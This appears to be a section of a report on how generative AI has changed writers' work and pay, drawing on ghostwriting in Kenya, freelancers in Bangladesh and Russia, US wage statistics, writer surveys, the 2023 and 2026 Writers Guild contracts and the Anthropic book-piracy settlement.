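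That was never a very secure basis for a living. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and detection software missed almost everything that the fine-tuned models wrote in the contest with MFA writers. *Kenya's academic writers scramble as AI takes jobs*, in People Daily, quotes a writer who says he refreshes his email all day for orders that never come. The article probably dates from late 2024 or later, because it quotes the *Harvard Business Review* piece on Demirci and colleagues' results. It repeats their finding that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid, but that doesn't help writers who get no orders.

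Some writers passed the loss on to others. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI is Disrupting the Cheating Industry* relays what Collins, a 27-year-old from central Kenya, told the news site Rest of World. He had been getting 50 to 70 assignments at the same point of the previous year, and he feared for his income in the long run. An article carried on downes.ca adds that he was using ChatGPT to produce text he used to outsource to other freelancers. Collins lost some customers but saved on labour, while those freelancers lost the work he had given them.

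### Who loses when cheating gets cheaper

The decline of this trade is hard to count as a purely social loss, because it sold fraud and 17 US states ban it. Times Higher Education's *‘The Shadow Scholars’*, about a documentary on the ghostwriters, quotes the sociologist Patricia Kingori, who says people are now graduating as doctors, nurses and lawyers with qualifications that Kenyan writers earned for them.

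But the fall in Kenyan incomes probably didn't make students any more honest. Most of those who stopped paying for essays seem to have gone on cheating with a free tool. In a January 2023 survey by an online learning company, only two months after ChatGPT's launch, 53 percent of more than 1,000 American students said they had used it to write an essay. The company may have reached students who were unusually keen on the tool, but even half that share would suggest that cheating continued without payment to writers.

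The ghostwriters had also gained little from their skill beyond the fees. Some of those in the documentary had written essays for students at Oxford, yet couldn't get jobs or research posts because they lacked the right qualifications. Ghostwriters who lose clients can't easily show new ones their past work, as copywriters can, because the essays counted towards other people's degrees.

### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

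For *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Naim Bin Hasan, a Syracuse University researcher who had freelanced online for three years, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers about the same problem. He conducted the interviews in Bangla between May and August 2025 and found participants through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had completed at least three paid projects, had earned more than $300 and had an active profile on a site such as Upwork or Fiverr. Twenty-five were students, and 18 supported their families fully or in part.

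The interviews lasted 45 to 70 minutes and included questions on whether AI had affected the participants' work and how it might change freelancing. Hasan then counted how many participants made each kind of remark.

| | All 30 | The 9 in marketing and writing |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI in their own work | 21 | 6 |
| Say AI is replacing freelance work | 16 | 4 |
| Both of the above | 13 | 3 |
| Say it is replacing other people or other work | 11 | 3 |
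| Say they must change their skills | 10 | 3 |
| Describe changed client expectations | 4 | 1 |
| Describe pressure on prices | 3 | 2 |

Most of the 11 people who said that AI was replacing freelancers didn't mean themselves. Five thought it would replace beginners or people who don't update their skills, three thought it would take basic tasks such as banners and short essays, and three thought it affected other trades. A web developer, for example, thought the damage was in graphic design and content writing. Yet most of the participants were students, so their clients may well consider them beginners.

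Sajjad Hossain (all names are pseudonyms) said that his community of freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now do it for $1 to $3. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. He had already left design for academic writing. Kenyan ghostwriters also call their work academic writing, but Hasan doesn't describe what he writes.

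Israt Jahan, who does search engine optimization and social media marketing, said that clients offer less than she asks and explain, "I can do this with AI, too." The client in the Chicago example already had a free draft, while her clients only say they could produce one. If she believes them or can't risk testing the claim, her price falls whether or not AI could have done the job.

Hasan calls the freelancers' position an "adoption bind". Each of them uses AI to keep up, but the price of the work drops when competitors and clients use it too. Suppose, hypothetically, that a product description pays $20 and takes four hours, which comes to $5 an hour. The first freelancer to use AI finishes in one hour and still earns $20. Once everyone uses AI, they undercut one another until the description sells for $5, and they are back to earning $5 an hour. Each freelancer then needs four times as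 many jobs to earn what they did before, and one who refused to use AI would earn $1.25 an hour.

This explanation depends on workers far outnumbering jobs, as earlier research on these platforms found. The tools also cost more relative to earnings at these prices. ChatGPT Plus, which some of the participants use, cost $20 a month in 2025, the price of four logos under the old rule and of between seven and 20 logos at the new rates.

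Hasan calls the bind a proposition for others to test. No participant said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices, and only three described price pressure at all. Their accounts of clients' motives are second-hand. A language model first sorted the answers, and Hasan changed six of the 96, but no second person checked his judgement. The entry requirements matter most for the question of who loses, because he interviewed only people with three completed projects and an active profile. That left out newcomers who never got started and anyone who had already given up. The study is good evidence of how clients can use AI in a negotiation, but it doesn't show how often they do.

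### Text work in Russia

The Higher School of Economics (HSE), a university in Moscow, examined freelance work in Russia as generative AI spread. Activity fell among freelancers who work with text, while marketing and programming had no comparable decline, according to a summary in the newspaper Izvestia (*Злоба пера*, 2026).

The contrast between fields makes a general slump in Russian freelancing a less likely explanation. Marketing is an especially useful comparison because its freelancers share many clients with copywriters. The Russian pattern also differs from that on the international marketplace Demirci and colleagues studied, where software posts fell too. But "activity" could fall because clients ordered less text or because writers left for better-paid work. Izvestia's summary gives the direction of the change but not its size, so it can't be compared with the 30 percent fall in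 writing posts on the international marketplace. It also doesn't mention fees, so it provides no evidence about the skill premium.

Figures for salaried jobs are worse, though they are weaker evidence about AI. According to 5-tv.ru's *Один копирайтер с ИИ вместо целого штата* (2026), job seekers in copywriting and editing posted more than 213,000 CVs on the recruitment site hh.ru in roughly the first nine months of 2026, while employers posted about 5,000 vacancies, or about one for every 43 CVs. The site's own figure for August was more than 80 people per job. Vacancies fell by 30 percent in marketing and 23 percent in media. Roman Adamenko of the recruitment firm Newstaff blamed AI and said that one competent copywriter using it now makes more sense than a large team. Without a figure for occupations that AI barely affects, it is unclear how much of the fall reflects a weaker economy.

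In a separate, broader HSE study, Andrei Ternikov and colleagues examined more than 700,000 vacancies posted on the same site between 2021 and 2025. They found no mass displacement of workers, only isolated signs of it in niches such as technical support and copywriting, according to Vesti.ru's *ИИ не отнимает работу у россиян* (2026). They also found that the extra pay employers once offered for AI skills is fading because employers now take those skills for granted. If the same happens in freelance writing, learning to use AI well would protect a writer's job for a while without raising their pay.

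Strebkov (2024) surveyed 778 people who find work through the Russian platform Freelance.ru. Many were already using AI, and most rated its abilities highly. Strebkov (2026) reports in *Freelancers’ Professional Activities under the Influence of Artificial Intelligence* that a year later more of them used it and their opinion of it had improved. Some of that change may reflect who was left to answer, since writers who had lost all their clients had little reason to stay on the platform.

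### Writing in a second language

None of the three cases is a fair test of whether AI helps people who write in a second language. Kenyan ghostwriters got their work because their English was already good, so AI had little to correct. Freelancers on the Russian platform mostly write in Russian for Russian-speaking readers. The Bangladeshi freelancers are the most likely to have benefited in this way, since many of their clients are abroad, but Hasan's paper doesn't discuss their English.

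The best support for the idea comes from an experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, in which ChatGPT made experts from non-English-speaking countries easier to spot. That advantage may not extend to writers. A data scientist sells analysis and needs good English only to get hired, but good English is a large part of what a writer sells, and clients can get it from ChatGPT themselves.

The evidence favours the second effect. Foreign clients replaced writers in Kenya with AI, and used the threat of doing so to push down prices in Bangladesh. This evidence is thin, consisting mostly of press interviews from 2023 and one set of 30 conversations. The Russian result is consistent with this pattern, but it concerns text work in general rather than cheap labour abroad.

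It is unclear whether writers in poorer countries lost more than writers in rich ones. AI has probably taken many short, cheap jobs, which make up much of what these freelancers sell. Hasan contrasts the Bangladeshi freelancers with 54 American knowledge workers in an earlier study, who expected AI to take over only menial tasks. The Bangladeshis agreed, but they made their living partly from such tasks. However, Siddiq and Zhang found that on Upwork, freelancers with low hourly rates lost a smaller share of their contracts than those with high rates, and rates there depend heavily on where people live. If that holds for writing, a writer in Dhaka may have lost work more slowly than one in Chicago. Siddiq and Zhang's main estimates don't answer the question, because they group a freelancer's country with their job title and description. Answering it would require counting writing contracts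 by the writer's country, before and after November 2022.

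## Copywriters, ghostwriters and staff writers: earnings and the shift to editing AI drafts

Staff writers are harder to drop than freelancers, so any effect of AI on their jobs or pay should show up later.

### What salaried writers earn

The US had 140,300 writing jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Writers and Authors*. The category includes copywriters, speechwriters, novelists and screenwriters, but not journalists, technical writers or public relations specialists. About 65 percent of these writers are self-employed. The Bureau's pay figures cover only the remaining third or so, because it collects them from employers.

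The 2024 row comes from *Writers and Authors salary* and the 2025 job count from WageDex's *Writers and Authors Salary*. Both are on websites that republish the Bureau's data.

| May | Writers on a payroll | Median pay | 90th percentile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44,240 | $67,120 | $133,460 | 1.99 |
| 2022 | 54,010 | $73,150 | $161,260 | 2.20 |
| 2023 | 49,450 | $73,690 | $148,240 | 2.01 |
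| 2024 | 47,800 | $72,270 | $133,680 | 1.85 |
| 2025 | 47,940 | $76,910 | $139,870 | 1.82 |

In May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out, a writer at the ninetieth percentile earned $88,110 more than the median writer, a gap of 120 percent. By May 2025 the gap had narrowed to $62,960, or 82 percent. Pay fell by 13 percent at the ninetieth percentile and rose by 5 percent at the median and 12 percent at the tenth percentile. Consumer prices rose by about 10 percent over the same period, so only writers near the bottom kept up with inflation.

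Half of the narrowing that looks like levelling had happened by May 2023, and much of that half probably came from Hollywood. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, film and video companies employed 4,510 writers at an average of $136,690 in May 2022, and 2,820 writers a year later, when screenwriters had just gone on strike. California lost 3,180 salaried writers that year, about 70 percent of the national decline, and average pay there fell from $129,340 to $108,640. New York's employers had the same access to ChatGPT, but they employed more writers that year, and average pay rose from $111,320 to $121,070.

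The ninetieth percentile of writers' earnings can fall even if nobody takes a pay cut. If 1,000 of the missing film writers had earned more than $161,260, their absence would have reduced the share of writers above that line from 10 percent to about 8 percent, and the ninetieth percentile would have fallen.

Advertising is a better place to look for an effect of AI because many copywriters work there. Agencies and related firms employed 8,180 writers in May 2022 and 6,560 a year later, a fall of 20 percent, and their average pay fell by 4 percent. Rising interest rates may have caused much of the fall in employment.

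The rest of the narrowing came between 2023 and 2025, which fits AI better as an explanation. But measuring from 2022 makes the changes look larger. The Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2020 give a ratio of 1.99, and the gap has narrowed less than half as much since then as it has since 2022. Employment also peaked in 2022, and the 2025 figure is still about 5 percent above 2019's. The Bureau's job count for 2023 had a standard error of 8.2 percent, so the 11 percent fall in employment since 2022 could be partly noise.

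The ratio is also an imperfect measure of the skill premium because it compares writers who do different kinds of work. The writer at the ninetieth percentile may write television drama in Los Angeles, while the median writer produces newsletters for a hospital in Ohio.

Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports an analysis that found 200,000 fewer creative and media jobs in the United States since ChatGPT's release. Salaried writers would account for only about 6,000 of those jobs, even counting from the 2022 peak in their employment. The total would also include jobs that film companies cut for reasons other than AI.

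The number of self-employed writers seems to be growing. According to WageDex, the Bureau previously forecast that writing jobs of all kinds would grow from 135,400 in 2024 to 140,300 in 2034, but they reached that level in 2025. Payroll jobs barely changed that year, so most of the increase was presumably people working for themselves. Some of them may be staff writers who lost a job and went freelance, and the count doesn't show how much work they have. The Bureau now expects no growth to 2035 and expects AI to dampen demand.

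### A survey of 1,190 writing professionals

Gotham Ghostwriters, an agency that finds writers for executives and authors, commissioned a survey of freelancers as well as staff. *A.I. and the Writing Profession* (Bernoff, 2025) reports the answers of 1,190 writing professionals and, separately, 291 fiction authors.

Among the professionals, 61 percent used AI at least sometimes and 26 percent used it daily. Use was highest, at 84 percent, among people who write "thought leadership" articles, which present an executive's or expert's ideas. It was 73 percent among content marketers, 68 percent among book ghostwriters, 60 percent among copywriters, 44 percent among journalists and 33 percent among copy-editors.

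Of the writers who used AI, 63 percent had it generate text that they then edited, while only 7 percent published its text without significant editing. Two thirds had decided for themselves to use AI for writing, and 14 percent said that managers required it.

Bernoff asked the 806 respondents who freelanced or worked at agencies of ten or fewer people how AI had affected their income. He grouped them by how much they used it. Advanced users work with AI daily and use it for at least six kinds of task each week, basic users for three to five, and dabblers for up to two. Non-users rarely or never use it.

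| | Income fell | No change | Income rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced users | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| Basic users | 36% | 56% | 8% |
| Dabblers | 42% | 52% | 6% |
| Non-users | 44% | 54% | 1% |
| Everyone | 40% | 53% | 7% |

Even among the advanced users, more people lost income than gained it. The survey recorded only the direction of the change, so a writer who lost one small client counts the same as one who lost all their clients. Bernoff doesn't break down the income answers by profession. The closest breakdown is for a question about the next five years, in which 80 percent of speechwriters, 77 percent of journalists and 59 percent of technical writers expected fewer opportunities.

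The report emphasizes that advanced AI users have a median income of $120,100, 64 percent more than non-users. The gap probably exists because people in well-paid corporate writing use AI more than people in badly paid trades do. Content marketers were four times as likely as journalists to be advanced users, and US reporters have a median salary of only $62,200. Dabblers, who often use AI for a single task such as suggesting titles, earn $101,200, slightly more than basic users and 38 percent more than non-users. Such light use is unlikely to raise a writer's income by $28,000 a year.

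Some of the gains from working faster go to employers and clients. Among the advanced users, 37 percent said that managers or clients expected them to produce more in the same time because of AI, compared with 23 percent of all professionals. About half were also very or extremely concerned that AI lets inexperienced writers produce text that substitutes for the work of experienced ones.

Layoffs were less common than the pessimism suggests. Of the people in companies and larger agencies, 10 percent said their organisation had laid off writers because it expected AI to make the rest more productive. Yet 43 percent of all the professionals personally knew a writer who had lost a job to AI. Both figures can be true because one laid-off writer may know dozens of others in the trade.

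The sample was not random. Professional associations, newsletters and marketing firms passed the survey on to writers in their networks, and those with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to respond, which could inflate the reported losses. Writers who had already left the trade probably no longer read those newsletters, and their absence would lower the reported losses. The average age was 51 and only a tenth of respondents were under 35, so the survey provides little evidence about beginners, who have seen entry-level projects disappear from freelance sites.

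### From writing drafts to correcting them

Brian Merchant, a technology journalist, has been collecting first-person stories for a series called "AI Killed My Job". The instalment on copywriters has 12 stories, including one from a writer reduced to editing AI text (Willison, 2025, *Copywriters reveal how AI has decimated their industry*). Chan (2025) retells several of these stories in *Copywriters Are Sharing What Three Years of AI Competition Actually Did*.

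Marcus Wiesner ran an agency that wrote website copy for startups and small businesses, mostly through Fiverr. It had eight staff and brought in $600,000 a year, but its revenue fell to less than $10,000 in 2025. Although Wiesner knew a good deal about which wording turns visitors into buyers, his clients had decided that ChatGPT's copy was good enough.

Other writers helped to build the tools that replaced them, so their employers and clients kept the use of their skills but stopped paying them. Jacques Reulet II went from training people to training AI to do the same work, and his employer laid him off in November 2025 once the AI was good enough. A marketing contractor lost work to a custom chatbot that the client's chief executive had built, probably using the contractor's own copy. An editor at the media data company Gracenote learned that two years of decisions about what to prioritise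 had gone into a tool that would let lower-paid workers overseas do the job.

A social media copywriter stopped getting work when her company moved its clients to fill-in-the-blank templates, which AI turned into posts. The company kept a few employees to run the system and did not tell the freelancers that it had dropped them.

A salary can delay a writer's loss of income. One communications worker at a non-profit has so little left to do that he plays solitaire on his phone for three or four hours a day. For now his employer still pays him for those hours, while a freelancer in the same position would earn nothing for them.

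For more than a decade, Brian Penny ghostwrote executives' articles for newspapers and business magazines. His most valuable skill was interviewing, because it got him ideas and experiences that weren't already online. Then the executives began using ChatGPT themselves, and his job became cleaning up its output. His writing income fell from $40,000–$50,000 a year to $12,000. He now makes $30,000 a year selling AI-generated images as stock pictures, so he has probably passed some of his loss on to illustrators and photographers.

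Merchant asked for stories from people whose work AI had damaged, so his collection can't show how common such losses are. Wiesner's figures are also revenue, not take-home income. The stories are better evidence of how clients replace writers. Most describe AI taking over the writer's job, often after a period in which the writer corrected its drafts. Hardly any describe a rival writer, good or bad, winning the job with AI's help.

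### What repair work pays

The growth in AI cleanup listings is less helpful to writers than it appears. Southern puts the number of posts behind the 87 percent rise on Freelancer.com at about 10,760 worldwide between August 2025 and June 2026. Graphic design was the largest category, ahead of video editing, proofreading and content writing. Upwork reported 70 percent more cleanup jobs than a year earlier, and Fiverr said searches for "AI cleanup" had grown more than twentyfold since 2023. But Upwork lost about three times as many entry-level posts in the first half of 2026 as Freelancer.com had cleanup posts of every kind.

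Nobody seems to publish what clients pay writers for editing AI drafts. The San Antonio Observer quotes Kiesha Richardson, a writer in Georgia, who says that about half of her work is rewriting AI articles. She often has to research the topic again and fix convoluted phrasing, but clients expect to pay less because they think she is touching up a finished piece.

The only job with a stated price is for illustration. The illustrator Todd Van Linda turned down a client's offer of about $500 to fix 13 to 15 AI illustrations for a children's book. The client expected each to take 15 minutes, which would have paid $133 to $154 an hour, more than twice Van Linda's usual $65. But another freelancer told the Guardian, whose report Southern summarises, that he spent two to three hours on each card of an AI-generated tarot deck. At that pace, the $500 job would pay $11 to $19 an hour.

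Suppose a writer normally gets $200 for an article that takes four hours, or $50 an hour, and a client with an AI draft offers $100 to fix it. Her hourly pay doubles if the work takes one hour but falls to about $33 if it takes three. A fixed price puts the risk of a bad draft on the writer, who usually can't tell how bad it is until she starts checking the facts.

### The translators' precedent

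Translators faced this problem years before ChatGPT. As machine translation improved, more of them moved from translating documents to correcting the software's output, a job called post-editing. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, points out that translation companies price post-editing lower than translating from scratch, even though correcting text that reads smoothly but is wrong can take more care.

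A translator who is paid less per word has to work proportionally faster to earn the same. Suppose she translates 300 words an hour at 10 cents a word, which is $30 an hour. If post-editing machine translation pays 6 cents a word, she has to correct 500 words an hour to match that. She might manage 800 on an easy manual and earn $48 an hour, but only 250 on a contract translation full of subtle errors, which would earn her $15.

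The shift to post-editing may also help explain why, as *AI and jobs* reports, Google Translate reduced translators' earnings but hardly changed their prices. If clients order fewer full translations and more post-editing, translators earn less even if neither rate changes.

Rajpal argues that writers now face the same pattern as translators, with less protection. Translators had professional associations that publish guidance on rates, which freelance writers on platforms usually lack. He also cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found that people pay less for AI-assisted work even when its quality is the same, because they think it took less effort.

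His evidence on current pay is thin. It comes from interviews with freelancers that he and others have yet to publish, and he gives no rates. His workshop paper sets out a position, so it's better read as a prediction.

### Whether correcting drafts wears away skill

Freelancers learn mostly by doing paid work. Rajpal expects clients to have them correct machine text instead of writing, which will make their own writing worse. Rajpal also expects pay for this checking to fall as clients come to think anyone can do it. Eventually, in this forecast, the models will improve until clients don't need checkers, and freelancers will have neither their old skill nor a new one to sell.

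Kym Dunbar, an Australian writer and editor, told the Guardian that she expects most of the work of making AI text sound human to disappear within five to ten years. That is plausible, and it could happen sooner given how fast the models have improved.

The claim that skill fades is harder to judge. Practising with AI improved people's unaided writing in the experiments by Lira and colleagues, but the participants saw a good example for a few minutes, whereas someone repairing AI articles spends all day on bad ones. Richardson's repair work does exercise her skills in researching, restructuring and cutting, which are most of what an editor does. She gets less practice at deciding what an article should be about, and that may be what a new writer most needs to learn.

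NYU Tandon's *Rivalry and Collaboration Attitudes* (2026) summarises a survey in which New York University researchers examined how attitudes to AI relate to skills among 403 professional writers in marketing, publishing, education and the arts. Writers who saw AI as a collaborator reported higher productivity and job satisfaction but put less effort into keeping up their skills. Writers who saw it as a rival put more effort into their skills and into relationships with colleagues, but they were no more productive or satisfied than others. They also had more experience with AI than people with neither attitude. In earlier interviews with 25 writers, the same team had found that those who see AI as a rival look for its weak spots, such as writing rooted in a particular town or community.

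The people who scored high on seeing AI as both a rival and a collaborator reported the most effort on their skills and were almost as productive as the pure collaborators. NYU Tandon's announcement says this combination "produces the best long-term outcomes", but the survey can't establish that because it found only associations between people's self-reported attitudes and work. Confident writers with plenty of good clients may find it easier to treat AI as a rival, so their success may have come before the attitude. The researchers also didn't assess anyone's writing, so more effort may not mean more skill, and pay wasn't among the outcomes.

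### Do judgement and subject knowledge earn more?

Consultants, platforms and many writers are optimistic that AI will handle the drafting and that clients will pay more for judgement and subject knowledge. Autor and Thompson's model supports this only if AI takes over the routine part of the job and leaves the hard part to writers.

Some pay figures support the hopeful view. The Bureau's median for technical writers, who need to understand machines or software, was $90,390 in May 2025, against $76,910 for writers in general. Specialist knowledge pays, but these figures don't show that it pays more than it used to. Pay in Washington, DC, is better evidence. Writers there earned an average of $105,100 in 2023 and a median of $129,300 in 2025. Averages are normally higher than medians, because a few people earn a great deal, so pay there must have risen steeply. Washington has a lot of speechwriters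 and policy specialists, which fits the hopeful view. But it had only 1,280 salaried writers in 2023, so a few well-paid newcomers could have moved the figure.

Salaried editors earned a median of $77,920 in 2025, slightly more than salaried writers, so editing for an employer pays at least as well as writing. Freelancers who correct AI drafts, however, report being paid less than for original work. Staff editors also commission pieces and decide what gets published, and an employer can judge their work over months, whereas a client on Freelancer.com sees one article and a price.

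Evidence from the freelance market points the other way. Siddiq and Zhang found that on Upwork, credentials and reputation came to predict less work in the trades most exposed to AI. Wiesner knew his clients' market well, but that didn't save his agency. Penny was good at interviewing executives for information a chatbot couldn't know, but they stopped supplying it.

Penny's experience suggests that judgement raises a writer's pay only where the buyer wants it and would notice if it were missing. A speechwriter in Bernoff's survey complained that clients and readers often don't mind whether the writing is accurate, as long as it gets done. Such a client has no reason to pay extra for someone who would catch the mistakes. A medical writer in the same survey has to check everything AI produces, and a client whose leaflet could give the wrong dose has a much stronger reason to pay for that checking.

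## Two attempts to shift the cost: the Hollywood writers' contract and the Anthropic settlement

Most clients can offer a writer any fee they like to correct an AI draft, but Hollywood studios hire screenwriters under a contract with a union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), which since 2023 has set a minimum price for repairing an AI script. Book authors sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and in July 2026 a judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement. The contract makes studios keep paying for work that AI could have made cheaper, while the settlement pays for copies of books that Anthropic downloaded before ChatGPT existed.

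### What the guild demanded

The guild's previous contract expired in May 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out. Studios had been looking for ways to get more work out of fewer writers, according to Henerson (2026) in the guild's magazine, and AI was one of the issues in the strike that followed. The table compares three AI demands that the law firm McGuireWoods lists with Article 72, the AI section of the agreement that ended the strike, as WGA (2023) published it.

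| Demand | What the 2023 contract contains |
|---|---|
| AI can't write or rewrite scripts | AI doesn't count as a writer, but studios may still generate scripts |
| AI text can't be source material | Unpublished AI text doesn't reduce a writer's fee or credit |
| Nobody can train AI on guild writers' scripts | No ban, and each side keeps its legal rights |

A studio must also tell writers when material it gives them came from AI. It can't require them to use a tool such as ChatGPT to write, though it can require them to use a plagiarism checker. Writers need the studio's consent to use AI themselves.

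### Paying for a screenplay instead of a rewrite

If a studio gives a writer an AI script and asks for a rewrite, it has to pay as if the writer had started from nothing. The table shows minimum fees for films that cost $5 million or more, from the WGA's *Schedule of Minimums* and *2026 Schedule of Minimums*. A treatment is a prose outline of the story.

| Job | September 2023 to May 2024 | May 2026 to May 2027 |
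|---|---|---|
| Polish | $21,328 | $23,077 |
| Rewrite | $42,653 | $46,152 |
| Page-one rewrite | – | $57,500 |
| Original screenplay without a treatment | $117,279 | $126,899 |

Without Article 72, a studio in 2023 could have generated a draft with AI, hired a writer to revise it and paid the rewrite fee of $42,653. Article 72 requires the studio to pay the full fee of $117,279, which is 2.75 times as much. For cheaper films the full fee is only about twice the rewrite fee ($61,990 against $30,273 in 2026). The full fee includes a supplement for writing without assigned material, which is $11,542 for these films according to the studios' bargaining body (AMPTP, 2026).

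The gap between the rewrite fee and the full fee is smaller if the studio wants two drafts, because the full fee includes the second. On a high-budget film in 2026, a single rewrite costs 64 percent less than the full fee, while two rewrites would cost $92,304, or 27 percent less.

The difference can also decide whether a writer has health insurance. In July 2025 a writer had to earn $46,759 a year to qualify for the guild's plan, and the threshold rises every July, according to the WGA's summary of the 2026 deal. A writer whose only job in a year was one rewrite at the 2026 minimum would fall just short, while a writer paid the full screenplay fee would easily qualify.

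If the AI draft is any good, the writer gains, because the fee stays the same and the work takes less time. Writers who use AI with the studio's consent gain in the same way, since the contract treats the result as their own work. By contrast, clients pay freelancers less to repair AI articles because a draft already exists.

The protection applies only to the first writer on an AI script, and anyone who later rewrites that writer's version gets the ordinary rewrite fee. It also covers only AI text that nobody has published or otherwise exploited. Studios have promised not to publish AI text just to get round the rule, but they could presumably still buy the film rights to an AI novel that somebody else had put on Amazon. The writer who adapted it would then get $103,822, the minimum for a script based on existing material.

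### Why the best-paid writers gain least

A minimum fee mainly helps the writers who earn it. Suppose a well-known screenwriter charges $400,000 for an original script and $150,000 for a rewrite (both numbers are invented), while a newcomer gets the minimum of $126,899 for an original. A studio with an AI draft must pay the newcomer $126,899 to rework it, but it could offer the well-known writer $150,000 without breaking the contract. The gap between their fees would shrink from about $273,000 to about $23,000.

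Without Article 72, the studio could offer the newcomer $46,152, and the well-known writer's lead would be about $104,000. So in this example the contract reduces the skill premium by raising the newcomer's pay. The well-known writer can refuse the job, and a studio willing to spend $400,000 on a script may not want to start from an AI draft.

Writers who negotiate above the minimum rely on their own bargaining power, though the guild helps by publishing what others earn. WGA East's *Screen Compensation Guide* (2025) covers nearly 800 deals for high-budget films and breaks them down by experience. First drafts accounted for more than half of the deals, so a large share of screenwriters' work could become rewriting if AI produced the first draft.

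### The 2026 agreement

Guild members voted 4,282 to 456 in April 2026 to approve a new contract that runs until May 2030 (WGA, 2026). The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* (2026) describes it as mostly about the union's struggling health plan. The contract keeps the 2023 AI rules and adds one on licensing (WGA, 2026). A studio must notify the guild in writing if it sells an outside company the right to train a public, commercial AI system on guild writers' scripts. The guild can then ask for a confidential meeting about the deal, including "remuneration, if any".

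The contract doesn't guarantee writers a share of the money. The WGA's web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes the notice as "including any remuneration for writers", which is more than the contract promises. A studio also owes no notice under this rule if it trains its own model or licenses scripts to a sister company.

It is unclear how far the guild has enforced the 2023 rules. On the same page, updated in November 2026, the guild promises strong enforcement and lists its work on AI, which consists of court briefs, letters, responses to consultations and support for bills. The page mentions no grievance or arbitration against a studio under Article 72. But the list covers policy work, so it might leave out such cases, and studios may be following the rules.

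Breaches of the writers' contract would be hard to spot. A writer knows that a script came from AI only if the studio admits it, and detection software can miss AI text.

### Will studios go elsewhere?

Article 72 binds only companies that have signed the guild's contract. Other producers can pay whatever they like for repairing an AI script, which gives studios a reason to move work outside the union. Paying for one rewrite instead of a full screenplay would save $80,747, which is 0.08 percent of a $100 million budget but 1.6 percent of a $5 million budget. Any move away from the guild is therefore more likely among low-budget productions.

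The contract also can't make studios commission more films. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the guild blames the industry's contraction for the drop in jobs. In television, the contract directly protects some jobs by requiring many series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner.

Few writers can benefit from these measures. Only 4,738 guild members voted on the new contract, and even if most members didn't vote, it covers a small minority of the country's writers.

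### What Anthropic is paying for

Thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two nonfiction authors sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on legally acquired books was fair use, but that Anthropic's downloading of books from pirate libraries was not. Anthropic settled before the trial scheduled for December. The Authors Guild, a US association of writers, gives this account in its guide *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*.

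Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that Anthropic trained Claude on the pirated copies. However, the authors' lawyers say in their slides for Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement* (2025) that Anthropic has certified that it trained no commercial model on the pirated datasets. Anthropic also agreed to destroy those files.

So the settlement doesn't pay anyone for training or for lost work. By Alsup's reasoning, Anthropic could have bought one copy of each book, trained on it and owed the authors nothing more. At a hypothetical average price of $20, the 482,460 titles in the settlement would have cost less than $10 million. But his ruling on training binds only the three authors who sued, and other judges may disagree.

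### About $3,100 a title

Authors and publishers have claimed 449,731 of the titles, or 93 percent, according to Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), which the authors' lawyers filed in September. The Authors Guild puts the typical claim rate in such cases at about 10 percent. The court awarded the lawyers $101.6 million, about a third of the $300 million they first requested, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). After fees and other costs, the payment should be about $3,136 per title, plus interest.

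The first instalment, $2,203.56 per title, was due to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic owes the last $450 million within 30 days of going public, which the Authors Guild says happened the week before, so that money should arrive in December. Payments will take longer for titles whose claimants disagree about the split.

A book qualifies only if it has an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and if Anthropic downloaded it from one of two pirate libraries in 2021 or 2022. It must also have a US copyright registration made within five years of publication, and either before the download or within three months of publication. US law allows fixed damages, which don't require proof of loss, only for works registered on time.

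Authors and publishers of most books split the payment equally unless their contract sets other terms. Textbooks have no standard split.

| Writer | Approximate total for one title |
|---|---|
| Self-published novelist with an eligible book | $3,136 |
| Novelist with a publisher, standard split | $1,568 |
| Each of two co-authors with a publisher | $784 |
| Author whose publisher never registered the copyright | Nothing |
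| Novelist whose first book came out in 2023 | Nothing |
| Ghostwriter who sold the copyright for a flat fee | Nothing |
| Copywriter or journalist with no book | Nothing |

The publisher Macmillan has offered to pay authors who missed out on the Anthropic settlement because it failed to register their books. A ghostwriter who gave up the copyright but still earns royalties may count as an owner. But one who was paid a flat fee has no claim, and the money may go to the person named on the cover.

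The Anthropic settlement pays nothing to novelists who began publishing in 2023 or later, though the flood of AI-written books on Amazon has probably hurt them most.

### Was it a good deal for authors?

Some class members argued that the settlement was too small, but the judge rejected this, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). Authors and publishers are getting about four times the minimum of $750 per title that US courts can award for wilful copying, though the maximum is $150,000. The Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement FAQ* argues that courts rarely award the maximum, especially in cases involving many works, and that appeals could have delayed payment for years. About 350 class members opted out and can sue on their own.

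The settlement is a much weaker remedy for cheap prose than the writers' contract. Anthropic pays the $1.5 billion once, however much text Claude goes on to write. The payment doesn't raise the cost of generating another product description, so Anthropic has little reason to charge more for one, and clients still have the same cheap alternative to hiring a writer. Article 72 of the writers' contract applies to each job, so a studio that wants a writer to rework an AI script for a high-budget film owes at least $126,899 every time.

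An AI company that has to buy or license its training books will pay more than one that pirates them, but these costs are also mostly one-off. Authors could use the dilution argument to seek damages for lost sales, which would be closer to compensation for cheap prose, but only copyright owners could bring such a case.

The payments also don't depend on how well anyone writes now. A bestseller and a forgotten monograph earn the same amount. A retired novelist with 30 eligible titles would get about $47,000 under the standard split, while one with a single title would get $1,568, or roughly a week's pay for the median salaried writer. Neither the settlement nor the guild's contract would compensate Marcus Wiesner for the loss of almost all his copywriting agency's revenue.
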